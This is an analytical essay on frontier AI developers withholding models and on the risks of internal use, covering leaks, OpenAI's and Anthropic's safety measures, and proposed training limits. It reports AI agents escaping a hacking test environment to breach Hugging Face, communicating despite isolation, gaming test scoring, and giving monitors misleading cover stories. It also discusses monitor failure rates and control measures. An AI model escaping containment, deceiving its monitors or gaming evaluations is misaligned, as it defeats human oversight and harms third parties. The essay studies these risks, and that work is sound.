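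Known secrets also vary widely in how long they lasted. The Chamberlens kept the forceps to themselves for over a century, while the flu papers were held back for six months. A developer can't use these cases to estimate the odds that its own secret will last, but it can learn some of the ways secrets fail. A colleague may refuse to cooperate, a spy may copy the plans, an outsider may notice the silence or make the same discovery, or the keepers may decide that secrecy is doing more harm than good. A developer can guard against spies, but it can do very little about what outsiders notice or discover.

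### Anthropic's draft announcement

In late March 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Fortune magazine learned of the model from a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in publicly accessible files online. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software and confirmed that it was testing a new model.

The exposure probably did little harm, because Anthropic was going to announce the model anyway and nobody got the weights, which companies guard much more carefully than drafts of blog posts. But it suggests that a model's existence is hard to keep secret. Hiding it means controlling every email, draft and conversation that mentions the model, and a single wrong setting was enough to reveal it at a company that takes security seriously.

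### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It also reported that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR judged that the attack was mainly an effort to learn how the test was scored.

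No criminal had asked for this, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer. At least one of the models involved was unavailable to the public, but withholding it did not protect Hugging Face. The unreleased model may not have been the only cause, however. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a scornful piece on a site that mostly repackages other outlets' reporting, says that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

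The breach happened during the kind of test developers rely on when deciding whether to withhold a model. Finding out whether a model can break into computers requires letting it try. Even a developer that doesn't sell the model would lose its main evidence about the danger if it skipped these tests.

Other companies and agencies may have had similar incidents. ITPro reports that the breach led to a series of admissions about misbehaving models, including one that hacked an Australian government website. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, but no court has tested that claim yet.

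### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026 Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on accounts from more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Mills also reported that recent advances in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research had shocked researchers, and that in internal tests the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

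Her sources gave two technical reasons. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a task and training strengthens those that score well. If breaking a rule raises the score, training can strengthen that too, and more capable models find more rules to break. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models reportedly write out less of it, and some have produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher warned that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

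The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed. Others wanted companies to keep future frontier models internal and sell outsiders business, science or mathematics products that draw on them, without giving direct access. Still others said companies should stop training new models entirely. Summaries of the article in NDTV Profit and Business Today both include the objection that internal use is also risky. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

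OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training, that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Readers can't check much of this. Two dozen people is a lot for a news story, but Mills does not say how many of them work at each company, how many have used the models, or how many want training to stop. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The headline, which calls the models too powerful "to ever release", goes further than most of what the sources say. But neither company denied having such models, and the mathematical results they had published that autumn are hard to explain without them. OpenAI had also reported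 two escapes by then, which supports the claim that the models are hard to contain.

### What internal use protects against

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI development published on 30 November, helps to explain why Anthropic answered as it did. It treats misuse and loss of control as separate risks with separate remedies. Misuse depends on a model's safeguards and how well the developer has tested them. Loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

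Keeping a model internal protects well against misuse by outsiders. A criminal without an account would have to steal the weights or bribe an employee to get an exploit from the model. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because the model is still running and may even have more opportunity to do harm. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI acknowledges that risk rises when a model enters internal use, since employees can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. A customer's chatbot usually doesn't have access to any of these.

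Suppose, with invented numbers, that an internal model takes a million actions a day and that one in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get around a restriction, which makes ten attempts a day. A monitor that stops 99% of them lets one through every ten days on average. Public release might multiply the number of actions by a hundred, so keeping the model internal reduces the number of failures. But a failure inside the company could do more harm than one on a customer's laptop, because it could corrupt the training of the next model.

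An internal-only policy also doesn't prevent misuse by insiders, the people whom critics of concentrated power worry about. An employee could use the model to spy on a rival, or an executive could order a version with a hidden loyalty. Software designed to detect disobedience by the model would not catch either, because the model would be following instructions. Shared logs, like those in *AI 2027*, or a rule that two people must approve sensitive work would help more, if executives can't disable them.

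For these reasons, official bodies and researchers have started to look inside companies. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while developers are still building a model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by a group that includes several of the researchers who drew up the disclosure questions, recommends that outside evaluators begin with how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do and how well it has aligned them. Zvi lists the four claims that Apollo Research will test at OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that tough tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. If all four are true, an internal-only policy is reasonably safe against loss of control, but no outsider has yet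 confirmed any of them.

If they can't be confirmed, the employees who want to stop training have a strong argument. A model that its developer can't control is dangerous as soon as it can act, and withholding it comes too late. Their critics can reply that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them, and that the least careful developer would gain most if the others stopped. The second reply is weaker against an agreement that binds every developer, which both companies' leaders were proposing by the end of November.

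### OpenAI's requirements of 18 November

OpenAI's rules already covered more than release. In 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* set two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI would not deploy a model that reached the lower threshold, High, until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reached the upper one, Critical, it also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. By August 2026, GPT-6 Astra was close to the Critical threshold for hacking, and the company was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement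 learning run on a frontier model. It acknowledged that AI safety cases were still far from the standard of those in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out requirements for research, internal use and public release in turn. ITHome reports the main changes:

- The company now wants stronger evidence throughout training that a model is behaving as intended, and accepts that this will delay releases.
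- It decided after the Hugging Face breach that it could not rely on sandboxes alone. Its training environments for frontier models no longer connect to the live internet, and several independent barriers surround them.
- A "Control Room" can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so individual research teams do not have to make their own.
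- During internal use, when the barriers are looser, it relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring for leaks of data or attempts to get around restrictions.

These measures address loss of control directly, unlike a refusal to sell. The weak point is internal use, where OpenAI loosens the barriers and has to rely on alignment and monitoring, both of which Mills's sources say are getting worse. Thirty-five seconds is quick for a human organisation, but somebody has to notice the problem first. The escape on 20 September depended on a configuration mistake, and a company that adds barriers has more settings to get wrong.

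### Pachocki's common limits

Four days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on how capable a model developers may build. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) called for companies to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before exceeding it, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning. He thought that as soon as 2027 AI might speed up its own development faster than monitoring improves. He did not specify the limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

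Pachocki suggested perplexity as the shared measure that a common limit would need. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability, *p*, to the token that comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. If *p* were one half for every token, log-perplexity would be about 0.69 and perplexity would be 2. Pachocki expected important new abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's data. He also expected models at that level to be better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make the tests less informative.

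Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noticed a technical problem with the measure the same day. Companies split text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln *p* adds up to 70 for each. If the first splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 140, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.50, and the second model seems far more advanced. Dividing by the number of letters instead would fix this, as long as everyone used the same passages.

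A second problem, harder to fix, is that perplexity misses progress made after the first stage of training. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists this among the weaknesses that Pachocki himself concedes. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable but does not lower its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and keep improving its model by reinforcement learning, the method that Mills's sources blame for much of the trouble. Pachocki does say that the limits should use other measurements too, and they would have to rely heavily on those to account for this later progress.

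On 30 November OpenAI went further and called for limits on how much smarter than people AI can be, which would rise as safety measures improve. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that developers would first have to prove they can monitor a model well enough, and that OpenAI would rather forgo superintelligence than risk losing control of it.

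### Anthropic's delay

Amodei's essay, published the same day, described steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable ones, and he wanted Congress to make every developer of such a model wait 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this proposal as a speed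 limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work will make AI turn out well.

The 14-day rule is unusual because it restricts the developer's own use of a model, while most withholding restricts only other people's. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. But the company mentioned the training delay to investors in October, before its shares went on sale, and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so the delay is more likely to be real. The 14-day rule is harder to verify because it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts. A study of how a model cheats on its training tests, for example, could make the next model both safer and more capable, and the same researchers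 might well be doing it on the first day.
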